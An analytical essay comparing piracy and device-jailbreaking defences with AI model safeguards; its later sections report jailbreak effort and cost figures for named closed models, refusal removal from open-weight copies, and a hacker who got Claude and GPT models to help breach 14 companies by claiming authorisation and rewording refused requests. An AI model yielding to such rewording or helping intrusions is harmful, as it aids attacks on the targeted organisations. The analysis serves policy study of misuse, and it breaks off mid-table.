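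A countermeasure can be worthwhile even if pirates recover from it, because it makes piracy more expensive. A $400 card that works for two years costs its owner about $17 a month. If DirecTV disables it after three months, it costs $133 a month, and many people would rather pay for a subscription at that price. DirecTV could repeat the attack because it never lost the ability to send signals to the cards. The link was one-way, though, so the company couldn't tell which viewers were using hacked cards.

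### Why supply and price may matter more than the lock

Biddle and colleagues argue that stronger copy protection can reduce sales, because a protected song costs money and does less than the free copy. An unprotected song is at least as useful as the free copy, so they expected sellers to earn more from unprotected files and advised companies to compete with piracy on convenience and price. By 2009, the major record companies had agreed to sell unprotected songs through Apple's iTunes store. Apple changed its prices the same year, so a simple comparison of sales before and after would not separate the effects of the two changes.

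A dispute between Apple and the American broadcaster NBC provided a cleaner test of supply. NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes in December 2007 and restored them in September 2008. Danaher and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, used the withdrawal to study what viewers do when a lawful source disappears. They compared piracy of NBC's programmes with piracy of its competitors' programmes. In simplified form,

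effect = change in piracy of NBC's programmes − change in piracy of competitors' programmes

The subtraction matters because Hollywood's writers were on strike that winter, which affected every network. The withdrawal increased piracy of NBC's programmes by 11%, while DVD sales of the same programmes didn't change. The strength of copy protection can't explain the increase, because the television programmes sold on iTunes were copy-protected. Some viewers who had been willing to buy copy-protected programmes turned to piracy when those programmes became harder to get.

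The size of the effect also shows that a good lawful service can attract some pirates while most keep pirating. If piracy rose from 100 downloads to 111, people would have made about nine in ten of those 111 downloads even with the programmes on iTunes.

Enforcing copyright can also raise sales without any change to copy protection. The same researchers estimate that digital music sales in France rose by 22% to 25% after people became widely aware of a law that penalised repeat infringers. They found that the closure of Megaupload, a popular file-sharing site, raised revenue from digital films by 6% to 10%.

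Streaming made getting music legally much more attractive. Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026) attributes the decline in music piracy to paid services with comprehensive libraries at a low monthly price, and to YouTube's huge free collection of songs. Films and series are still scattered across many services, so a viewer may need several subscriptions to see everything she wants. This may explain why streaming has done less to reduce video piracy.

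People who still copy music have changed their tools. According to Bulgarian music industry figures in OFFNews' *Близо 110 милиона посещения на пиратски сайтове у нас отчита доклад*, nearly 80% of music piracy worldwide now involves stream-ripping, which saves songs from streaming services as files. In Bulgaria, though, older file-sharing sites still get about 84% of the visits.

### What a few weeks are worth to a publisher

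Denuvo is a protection system that publishers add to PC games to stop people from running unlicensed copies. The researcher William Volckmann estimated how much this temporary protection is worth by studying 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, a large online games shop, between September 2014 and December 2022.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less than it would have with the protection intact. The loss is about 5% if the crack comes six weeks after release, and close to zero after twelve weeks. It shrinks because most PC games earn little after their first twelve weeks.

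Volckmann had no direct sales figures, so he used Steam reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. TweakTown quotes him as relying on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked" to separate the effect of piracy from other influences. But crackers may choose games that attract a lot of attention at launch, and interest in those games may fade quickly even without a crack. That would make early cracks look more harmful than they are. Press accounts disagree about the average loss, with heise online's *Games* giving 15% and Slashdot 19%.

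A publisher can use estimates like these to decide whether protection is worth buying:

expected loss = Σ p(w) × L(w)

Here p(w) is the chance that the first crack appears in week w, and L(w) is the share of revenue lost if it does. Suppose that crackers break three in ten protected games in the release week, another three after six weeks and the rest too late to matter. The expected loss is 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%, or 7.5%. If the same game would lose 20% without protection, Denuvo saves 12.5% of revenue, or $6.25 million on a game that could earn $50 million. The publisher has to compare this with Denuvo's fee and with any sales it loses because customers dislike the software. The 20% for an unprotected game is also a guess, because every game in the study had Denuvo.

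Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove copy protection after twelve weeks with minimal losses and might win over customers who dislike it. DonanımHaber's *Denuvo koruması bir kez daha aşıldı* reports that some publishers, including Square Enix, already tend to remove it after about six months.

### Denuvo's record in 2025 and 2026

Denuvo had given many games months of protection, but crackers weakened it badly in 2026. An anonymous cracker called voices38 had broken the protection on Doom: The Dark Ages in 2025, and in early 2026 broke it on Resident Evil Requiem within weeks of the game's release, a speed Outlook Respawn describes as unheard of. By then, others had found an even faster way around the protection.

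That method uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath Windows and returns false results to Denuvo's checks. Pirated copies of some games began to appear on the day of release. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* reports that a Reddit list of Denuvo games that nobody had yet cracked or bypassed reached zero on 27 April. People who follow piracy closely, not independent testers, compiled the list, and it excluded games that need an online server.

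The bypass put its users at serious risk. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses* explains that users had to turn off several Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which Microsoft developed to keep tools such as Mimikatz from stealing passwords. People behind the bypass warned about the risk. Cautious players still had a reason to buy the game or wait for an ordinary crack, so a release-day bypass may have cost publishers less than the 20% that Volckmann estimated for a release-week crack.

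Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised countermeasures. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* describes one apparent response: several 2K games began to require an online check every 14 days. The check gives the publisher a regular connection to the game, a little like DirecTV's channel to its cards. It also makes the game less useful to paying customers who spend long periods offline.

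Ordinary cracks became more frequent over the summer, and voices38 released five on a single day in September. None of those games had come out in 2026, so by Volckmann's estimates their publishers probably lost almost nothing. On 14 September, Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, the company doesn't own the copyright in the games, so it relied on an American law against bypassing digital locks.

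The lawsuit appeared to deter some people at first. DenuvOwO, the group behind the hypervisor bypass, reportedly disbanded, and a well-known forum removed links to its releases. A piracy source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* said this was probably because of the lawsuit. The article predicted that others would copy the group's method fairly easily, since it relied on common open-source tools. Another group, RUNE, released a crack for Assassin's Creed Mirage. On one powerful computer, the cracked game ran about 15% faster on average than the protected version.

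In October, GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* reported that voices38 had published nothing for more than a month. In November, voices38 cracked Phantom Blade Zero less than a month after its release. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* says the game had already sold more than 4 million copies, but that total covers all platforms. If the loss from a crack falls steadily between Volckmann's estimates for the release week and week six, a crack after about four weeks would cost the publisher roughly 10% of PC revenue. Denuvo would still have saved the publisher about half of what a release-week crack would have cost.

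Denuvo has not identified the cracker known as voices38. A court allowed it to demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. According to IT之家's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026), Discord had almost no data, Reddit objected, and Valve supplied records for seven accounts that voices38 denies owning. In late November, Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days.

Traditional Denuvo cracks depend on a few highly skilled people. If they stop, the supply of new cracks can shrink quickly, though their existing cracks remain available. A lawsuit against one cracker might therefore protect future games better than stronger copy protection would. Such a lawsuit would do less against the hypervisor bypass, which more people can reproduce.

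### Is piracy falling?

The latest surveys and counts mostly show small declines in piracy. Many come from industry bodies, which have an interest in showing both that piracy is serious and that enforcement works. *Survey* (Mann, 2026) covers the Asia-Pacific region, *Italy* (Pekic, 2026) covers Italy, and *France* (Paoli-Lebailly, 2026) covers France. The American figures come from Advanced Television's article and the Bulgarian ones from OFFNews.

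| Place | Who produced the figures | What they measure | Latest result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Asia-Pacific markets | Coalition Against Piracy, with YouGov | Share of consumers who use pirated video | 44% in 2026 | Down from 46% in 2025 |
| Italy | The industry body FAPAV, with Ipsos | Share of people who pirate films, television or sport | 37% in 2025 | Down 4% from 2024 |
| France | Arcom, the media regulator | Illegal viewing of sport and entertainment | – | Down 4% in 2025, and 34% since 2021 |
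| United States | Statista, a data company | Share of streaming users who had accessed paid content for free in three months | 37% in early 2026 | – |
| Bulgaria | Music producers' association | Visits to music piracy sites | Nearly 110 million in 2025 | Down 1% from 2024 |

The percentages aren't comparable between countries. The Italian and American results are both 37%, but the American survey covered only people who had recently streamed music or video. Trends within one series are more informative. In Singapore, the share of consumers using pirated video fell from 38% to 25% in a year, which the Coalition Against Piracy attributes to prosecutions and regular blocking of pirate sites.

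Some of the declines may partly reflect people moving to other illegal sources. Arcom credits enforcement for the 34% fall in France, but Paoli-Lebailly also reports rapid growth in illegal sports broadcasts over internet television services and VPNs, which hide a user's location. In three years, Arcom blocked 2,583 copies of sites it had already blocked. In Indonesia and Vietnam, more than half of the respondents who knew of blocked services said they had stopped using them or used them much less. The question was about those services, so some respondents may have moved to others. Both countries still had piracy rates above 50%.

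These surveys are also poor evidence about the use of circumvention tools. Someone who watches a film on a pirate site doesn't have to break any copy protection, because the site's suppliers have already obtained the film. If a million people watch one unprotected copy, a survey may count a million pirates when only one person used a circumvention tool. Far fewer people could use these tools without any drop in piracy, and better lawful services could reduce piracy while the tools still work.

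In the Asia-Pacific survey, 73% of people who used piracy said they would pay for legal content in some form if pirate services disappeared, but only 42% said they would consider a paid streaming subscription. People often buy less than they say they will in surveys, so even the 42% may overstate how many would subscribe.

### Which lessons carry over to AI models?

The refusals in an open-weight model have much the same weakness as the DVD lock, because no fix can reach the copies people already have. Removing the refusals takes much less skill than a traditional Denuvo crack, so suing a few talented people would do little to reduce the supply of unrestricted models.

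Closed models avoid the basic problem of copy protection because customers receive answers and never hold the model. Their developers also have more control than DirecTV did, since they can see requests as well as change the service. Distillation is the nearest equivalent to recording a film from the screen, but the new model may be worse than the original, whereas a digital copy of a film can be identical.

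The evidence about price and convenience applies to some users of unrestricted models. A security tester or novelist may download one because the ordinary version rejects harmless requests, and might switch back if a lawful service worked better. But a criminal who wants to break into a company has no lawful service to switch to, so the success of music streaming is weak evidence that cheaper or more helpful closed models would reduce deliberate attacks.

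AI models used for attacks also lose their value faster than copied films. People may still want to watch a film copied in 1999, but such a model becomes less useful as newer models are released and defenders repair the flaws it can find. Delaying its release can therefore reduce what an attacker gains from it, but that depends on what defenders do with the extra time. A game publisher benefits from each week without a crack because people are buying the game, whereas a company that leaves its computers unpatched for six months gains very little from a six-month delay.

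## Why did the unlocking of phones and consoles decline?

Millions of people once used free tools to remove Apple's restrictions from their iPhones, a practice called jailbreaking. Few people can jailbreak a recent iPhone, because Apple has made the phones much harder to break into. Fewer people also want to, because Apple has added many of the features they jailbroke for. Skilled hackers still get into new iPhones, but they tend to keep their methods secret, sell them or report them to Apple. Game consoles have a more mixed record. Hackers took more than 12 years to break into the original Xbox One, but they reported progress against the PlayStation 5 and Nintendo's Switch 2 in October 2026.

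### From a website to tools for old phones

An iPhone normally runs only software that Apple has approved. A jailbreak exploits flaws in the phone to remove that restriction, so the owner can install any program and change how the system looks and works. According to VICE's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, one early set of instructions had 74 steps. In October 2007, a website called JailbreakMe let people jailbreak an iPhone by visiting it. It worked on the display phones in Apple's shops, and Apple later blocked the site on the shops' Wi-Fi. In February 2008, before Apple had its own app store, Jay Freeman launched Cydia, a store for unapproved apps and modifications.

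Public tools later fell behind the phones. In mid-2017, the newest one did not work on any version of the iPhone's operating system (iOS) released after July 2016. Clubic's *La renaissance du jailbreak* (2026) says unc0ver, in 2020, was the last tool to work on the newest iPhones of its day.

In August 2026, Lars Fröder released Dopamine 3.0, the first public jailbreak for iOS 26, which Apple had released 326 days earlier. On iOS 26 it works only on devices with older chips, such as the iPhone 11. DonanımHaber's *iOS 26 için ilk jailbreak aracı "Dopamine 3.0" yayınlandı* lists the iPhone 13, 14 and 15 as supported only up to iOS 17.3.1, apart from a few test versions. Apple doesn't let owners go back to those versions, so anyone who keeps a recent iPhone updated can't use the tool.

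### How many people jailbroke?

The best usage figures are old and weak. Freeman said in 2011 that Cydia had 4.5 million weekly users, but he ran Cydia and had a reason to make it look popular. Trend Micro's *Poisoned Apples* reports that owners jailbroke nearly seven million Apple devices with evasi0n, a tool released in February 2013. Trend Micro sells security software, and it doesn't explain who counted the devices or over what period. The figures also count different things, weekly users and jailbroken devices, so they don't show that jailbreaking grew between 2011 and 2013.

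Later writers describe the decline without counting users. In *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren't released as frequently as they once were*, a writer for the jailbreaking news site iDownloadBlog remembers new modifications coming out every day, often several times a day. By about 2024, roughly one came out each week, according to the site's *With iOS 26 over the horizon*. If both recollections are right, output fell by at least 85%.

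People can keep using old modifications, so the number of users may have fallen by less. The lack of tools is better evidence of a decline, because almost nobody can jailbreak a fully updated recent iPhone if no public tool works on it.

### Which explanation fits the timing?

American law can't explain the decline. Apple claimed in 2009 that jailbreaking was illegal, but the Librarian of Congress exempted it from the ban on breaking digital locks in 2010, before evasi0n came out.

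Apple removed many of the reasons to jailbreak by improving the iPhone. The first iPhone had no games and no way to install them. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, but millions of people were still jailbreaking in 2013, so the lack of apps can't have been the only motive. Freeman says people also wanted themes and copy-and-paste. Apple added features like these over many years, which could explain a slow loss of interest, but not why people who still wanted a jailbreak had to wait so long for one. In 2016, they asked hackers for release dates so often that the question had become a joke.

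Stronger protection explains the waiting much better. iDownloadBlog's writers date the slowdown to somewhere between iOS 9 and iOS 11, which Apple released between 2015 and 2017. In 2016, Apple's head of security, Ivan Krstić, said that a jailbreak now required between five and ten separate flaws. If a jailbreak needs k flaws, and each has an independent chance q of becoming public while it still works, then

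P(public jailbreak) = q^k

If developers have a 70% chance of getting each flaw they need, a jailbreak that needs five flaws has a 17% chance of appearing, and one that needs ten has a 3% chance. Real flaws aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but one missing piece can still block a jailbreak. In iOS 16, developers had a public exploit for the kernel, the core of the operating system, but couldn't build a full jailbreak because they had no way around another layer of memory protection.

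Dopamine 3.0 provides a cleaner comparison. An iPhone 11 and an iPhone 15 with iOS 26.0 have much the same features, and the same small community wants to unlock both, but the tool works only on the iPhone 11, most likely because the phones' hardware protection differs. This is good evidence about what limits the supply of tools, but not about how many people would use them.

Exploits fetched high prices partly because protection had improved. Luca Todesco, an Italian hacker, jailbroke the iPhone 7 within hours of receiving it in 2016 but never released his method. VICE estimated that the jailbreak was worth up to $1 million on the market. Freeman put Cydia's annual revenue at $250,000 in 2011, so one sale could have brought in up to four times as much. The comparison is rough, because the same article also says Cydia earned "millions" at its height. Sellers also have to keep the flaws secret,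 because Apple fixes them once they are public. In the same period, Apple began paying for reports of flaws, which gave hackers a lawful reason not to publish.

Recruitment is harder to date. Some of the early jailbreakers had joined Apple or security companies by 2017. Others left much later, including CoolStar and Linus Henze, who worked on jailbreaks for iOS 15 before Apple hired them. So recruitment can't have started the slowdown by itself, but it did more harm once only a few people had the skills.

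Freeman describes the rest of the decline as a "death spiral", in which fewer users attract fewer developers, who give people fewer reasons to jailbreak. Something must have started the spiral, and stronger protection is the best explanation. The spiral could also have kept interest low even when a new tool appeared.

Two other changes came too late to have caused the decline. The European Union made Apple accept rival app stores in March 2024. Since March 2026, Vietnam has required banking apps to block jailbroken phones, according to Soha's *Người Việt bẻ khóa iOS 26 thành công*. Both could still discourage a revival, because rival app stores give people a lawful alternative and the banking rule makes a jailbroken phone less useful.

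### The flaw that Apple couldn't fix

In 2019, a hacker called axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM, which holds the first code an iPhone runs when it starts. This code is part of the chip, so Apple couldn't change it on phones it had already sold. The exploit worked on models up to the iPhone X, but mass jailbreaking didn't return on those phones, which suggests that a shortage of exploits wasn't the only obstacle.

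Checkm8 exploited a permanent flaw but didn't make jailbreaking popular again. It was also much less convenient than JailbreakMe, because the user needed the phone in hand and a cable to a computer, and had to run the exploit again each time the phone restarted. Schneier (2019), in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, quotes a researcher who expected it to have no effect on normal users because there were "too many extra hurdles". Checkm8 is therefore weak evidence that people had lost interest, and better evidence that a permanent flaw doesn't guarantee a popular tool.

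Checkm8 let enthusiasts keep jailbreaking their older iPhones through several updates. But newer models had chips without the flaw, and in 2023 Apple dropped the last vulnerable iPhones from iOS 17. Apple never repaired the flaw in the older phones, but it could wait for people to replace them.

### Where the exploits went

Attacks on iPhones continued as public tools declined. In 2016, researchers caught government hackers using a jailbreak to spy on people. In 2021, the research group Citizen Lab found that NSO Group's Pegasus spyware used an exploit that took over an iPhone through a message, without the owner touching anything. In September 2026, Apple fixed another flaw after a report that somebody may have used it against "specific targeted individuals", according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). Owners of the iPhone XS and XR,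 which can't run the newest systems, waited four more weeks for the same fix.

Hobbyists had once published jailbreaking methods that attackers could copy, but later they sometimes had to wait for investigators to discover better methods used in spyware. Developers got past the iOS 16 security layer that had blocked them only after the security company Kaspersky exposed a spying campaign called Operation Triangulation. The spies' method of bypassing that layer became public, and Fröder used it in the second version of Dopamine.

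In October 2026, the security company Calif showed how far private jailbreaking was ahead of public tools. Its jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro survived a restart, which Dopamine's doesn't. A week later it jailbroke Apple's new iPhone Duo within hours of the phone going on sale. *iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026) reports that Calif used AI but gave no details, and that it doesn't plan to release a tool for ordinary users. Apple fixed most of the flaws three days after the Duo's launch.

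The decline of public jailbreaks could be good for most iPhone owners. An exploit worth $1 million is too valuable to use on random people, because each use risks exposing it. Public jailbreaks also put their users at risk, because a jailbroken phone has fewer defences. Malware called AdThief reportedly infected more than 75,000 jailbroken phones. A journalist or dissident whom a government wants to watch benefits much less from the decline, because spies can afford expensive exploits.

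### Did consoles become harder to unlock?

Console makers have more legal protection against jailbreaking than Apple does. American law bans breaking digital locks unless the Librarian of Congress grants an exemption, and the exemptions that allow phone jailbreaking don't extend to consoles (Hawking, 2026, *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*).

The Xbox One is the best example of a console resisting attack. Microsoft released it in 2013, and in March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen presented what Pure Xbox (2026) calls its first major hack. The console's boot ROM checks all later software before it runs. The designers also disabled the connections that engineers use to inspect a chip, and added random delays to make attacks harder to time precisely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says the whole design depended on the boot ROM staying secure.

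Gaasedelen broke the original Xbox One by briefly cutting the chip's voltage at two precise moments. The first cut made the chip skip a step that sets up its memory protection. The second disrupted a copying operation, which made the chip jump to code he had supplied. Microsoft can't fix this with an update, but XboxDynasty's *Xbox One* (2026) reports that only about one attempt in a million succeeds and that the later Xbox One S and One X aren't vulnerable. At four attempts a second, a million would take about three days. The owner also has to remove parts from the circuit board, so few people are likely to do it at home.

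Good design probably explains much of the 12 years, but fewer people may also have tried. Microsoft's Developer Mode lets owners run their own programs, and many use it for emulators, which play games made for other consoles. According to Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026), some people in the community considered hacking unnecessary for this reason. Looking at one console isn't enough to separate the two explanations. A better test would compare similarly secure consoles with and without an official way to run other software.

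News from October 2026 counts against a steady decline. *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) describes a video that appears to show a kernel exploit on the PlayStation 5's newest software. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that someone jailbroke the Switch 2 with help from OpenAI's Codex, a programming assistant, but adds that the jailbreak isn't a one-click hack. Neither report shows how many owners have unlocked a console. A demonstration may also never become a tool that ordinary people can use, as happened with Todesco's.

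If AI did make these hacks easier, it could weaken one cause of the decline in jailbreaking. Apple and private buyers could reduce the supply of public tools because few people had the skills to make them. If an AI model supplies some of those skills, losing each recruit matters less. But Codex belongs to a closed developer, so the Switch 2 case is weak evidence about open-weight models. Defenders also use AI models. Apple's October update credited OpenAI with finding four of the flaws it fixed and Anthropic with three.

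Microsoft has chosen to work with people who modify games, and in October it announced a division called Xbox Labs. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) says Microsoft has a better chance than its competitors of making this work. If owners can do more of what they want officially, fewer of them will need a jailbreak.

### Do stronger defences raise the price of cheating?

Unlike the jailbreaking record, the record on cheating software for online games includes current prices. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied 11 popular PC shooting games. Typical cheats show opponents through walls or aim the player's gun. Game companies use anti-cheat software to detect cheats and ban the players who use them.

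The researchers wrote 14 tests, such as changing a game's files or inserting code while it ran, and ranked each game's defences by what they blocked and how severely they punished it. They then collected cheat prices from 21 websites and recorded for 37 days whether the sellers listed each cheat as working.

The games with stronger defences had more expensive cheats. The correlation between strength and average price was 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. A game's popularity had almost no relationship with price. Stronger defences also went with less reliable cheats, at a correlation of −0.765. Cheats for Valorant, which had the strongest defences, worked 50% of the time on average, compared with 86% for Counter-Strike 2, which ranked near the bottom. The cost of a month of working use is

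effective price = monthly price / share of time the cheat works

so a $50 cheat would cost $100 per working month in Valorant and $58 in Counter-Strike 2.

The correlation with price is probably slightly overstated. Prices for the same game varied so much between websites that the researchers used averages, which hides most of that variation. Several of the 11 games share the same anti-cheat software, so they aren't 11 independent tests. A company that invests in strong defences may also differ in other ways that affect prices.

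Despite higher prices, the researchers found cheats on sale for every game, and games with stronger defences didn't have fewer cheats on sale. They estimated from visits to 80 websites that 30,000 to 174,000 people bought cheats each month. They had no sales records for most sites, so they assumed that between 0.7% and 4% of visits led to a purchase. Court records for one seller showed 5,848 sales of Destiny 2 cheats in 19 months, more than the 3,699 implied by their upper estimate. The study doesn't compare the number of cheaters in each game, so it can't show how many people a high price puts off.

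Lawsuits moved some of the trade in game cheats elsewhere. Bungie, which makes Destiny 2, sued several cheat sellers. All of them stayed in business, but only one still sold a Destiny 2 cheat. This helped Destiny 2, but the sellers may have turned their attention to other games.

Cheat developers often recover quickly because their customers keep paying. After an update strengthened one game's defences, five cheats went offline for two to seven days and then returned. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes a more demanding defence that gives each player a slightly different version of the game and keeps changing it. A cheat that reads information from a fixed place in memory then has to work for many versions at once.

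### What does a released AI model lack?

Use of unlocking tools fell most clearly where the company kept some control over the product and most users had a lawful way to get what they wanted. Both conditions held for Apple. Game companies also control updates and servers, but they can't offer cheaters the unfair advantage they pay for while keeping the game fair, and the market for cheats has survived.

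| Product | What the defender still controls | Lawful substitute | Public tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Chips, updates and approval of apps | Official features and, in Europe, rival app stores | Rare, and mostly for older phones or systems |
| Original Xbox One | Chips and updates | Developer Mode, for some uses | No major hack for 12 years, then one that few owners could repeat |
| Online PC games | Updates, servers and bans | None for people who want to cheat | On sale for every game studied |
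| Open-weight AI model | Nothing in copies already released | Closed models for ordinary work, but not for attacks | Thousands of versions without refusals |

A released model therefore lacks the defender's control completely, and it has a lawful substitute only for people who don't want to attack anyone.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't wait for people to replace it, as Apple could with the iPhones vulnerable to checkm8. People replaced their old iPhones because they wanted new hardware and apps that needed newer systems. A downloaded model keeps working on new computers, and its owner loses nothing by refusing updates. The owner has a reason to replace it only when a better model comes out, and if that model is also open-weight, its developer will have just as little control over it.

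## Do stronger safeguards on closed AI models reduce misuse or move it to open models?

Expert testers can still get past the safeguards on closed AI models, but the best-protected ones now take them hours instead of minutes. Nobody has measured whether this has reduced misuse overall, because someone refused by one model can try another. Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. In the case documented in the most detail, the hacker had little reason to switch to open models because the closed ones almost never refused his requests.

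### Which safeguards survive a release?

The developer of a closed model can keep improving its safeguards. The filters are often small AI models that check individual requests and answers. Monitoring covers longer stretches of activity, because twenty requests that each look harmless may together amount to a break-in. Identity checks limit the strongest models to known customers. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Account bans are easier to get around, as the resellers in Anthropic's distillation case showed.

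AISI notes that developers can't apply these measures to private copies of an open-weight model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screens risky requests and monitors what the model does on its hosted service for GLM-5.3. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and only that training comes with the downloaded weights.

In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The 100% came from a copy the researchers had altered to stop it refusing. Kumari reports that the alteration cut refusals from above 90% to about 2% and 3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, but left the model's general scientific ability about the same. An attacker therefore loses little quality by using an altered copy.

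Anthropic was comparing a rival's model with its own, but the nonprofit SaferAI found a similar contrast. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, even unmodified, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add its own safeguards. Mistral, a French developer, has released a small model for this purpose that screens text and images against written rules. But an attacker who runs a private copy of an open-weight model has no reason to install the screening model.

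Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge for users to extract. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, though it is unclear how precise the technique can be. It is probably harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons, because finding a software flaw and repairing it require much of the same knowledge.

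### How much harder have closed models become to misuse?

A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to defeat safeguards had risen sharply, though. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times as much effort.

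The fortyfold increase comes from comparing two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't mean closed models in general became 40 times harder to misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of AISI gives figures of five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Davies also estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

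More capable models weren't reliably harder to misuse either. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

Tests from 2026 suggest that strong protection now extends to hacking requests, but only at some companies. AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

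In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and used a program to recombine them into new attacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated how much an attacker with the same program would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

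| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |

These costs are for a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested only a selection of attacks, so finding no universal jailbreaks doesn't mean none exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone has since used a universal jailbreak to get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

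According to the same article, the US government responded unusually strongly to an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. It shut down access to the model days after launch, even though the jailbreak covered only a narrow range of hacking requests.

### Why might a harder jailbreak not mean less misuse?

Only one person has to find a jailbreak before others can use it. Leaving aside the price of running the model,

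cost per use = cost of finding the jailbreak / number of uses before the developer blocks it

A $14,000 jailbreak that works ten times costs $1,400 per use. If its discoverer shares it and people use it 1,000 times, the cost falls to $14 per use. How quickly the developer blocks a jailbreak therefore matters as much as how hard it is to find, and neither AISI's figures in hours nor FAR.AI's in dollars measure that speed. The developer of an open-weight model can never block the jailbreak, so the cost per use keeps falling as people reuse it.

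Attackers can also choose the easiest model to jailbreak that is good enough for the job. If Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times harder to jailbreak, an attacker who could manage with Grok 4.5 would still pay $24. Stronger safeguards on the best models would deter only attackers who need those models.

Some attackers don't need a jailbreak. In June 2026, the security research group OALABS described a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS had obtained his working files from a compromised server he was using for attacks. He had little skill and often gave Claude only vague instructions, leaving it to find weaknesses and write the exploits.

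The hacker told the models that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and he got past every objection by rewording the request. Tom Uren, who reported the case for Risky Business, argues that it doesn't necessarily show that safeguards are ineffective. A professional tester and a criminal can send the same request, so a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish them.

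A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 90 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so more than 90% of blocked requests would be legitimate.

Identity checks reduce this problem because they give the developer information that isn't in the request. A verified security company can get access that an anonymous customer can't. But the check has to cover the people who use the account as well as the organisation that registered it, and criminals can still steal or rent a legitimate customer's access.

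Strict safeguards can also lead defenders to use open models. Axios reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after closed models had declined to help. If more people use open models for security work, many of them could therefore be trying to stop attacks.

### What happens to the people a safeguard blocks?

A blocked user may give up or find a way around the safeguard. He may also switch to an open-weight model, or to a closed service that is older or less well protected. Whether he gives up or switches, the developer sees only that the user's requests stop.

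Suppose 1,000 people are misusing a closed model and a new filter blocks 600 of them. Of those 600, 300 give up, 150 move to another closed service, 100 move to an open-weight model, and 50 find a way around the filter. The number of people misusing the original model falls by 55%, to 450, but the number misusing any model falls by only 30%, to 700.

The safeguard may reduce harm by more than that if the replacement models are worse, because someone who moves from the best closed model to one that can't build a full exploit may fail at the same attack. It may reduce harm by less if the people who give up were never likely to do much damage.

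Misuse may move to less protected closed services more often than to open models. AISI found that its experts could defeat poorly defended closed systems about as quickly as open-weight ones. The closed service is easier for someone without powerful hardware, because the provider runs the model. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several other models when one refuses, and concludes that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models.

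To separate these outcomes, researchers would need records from outside the company that tightened its safeguards:

| What blocked users do | What the records would show |
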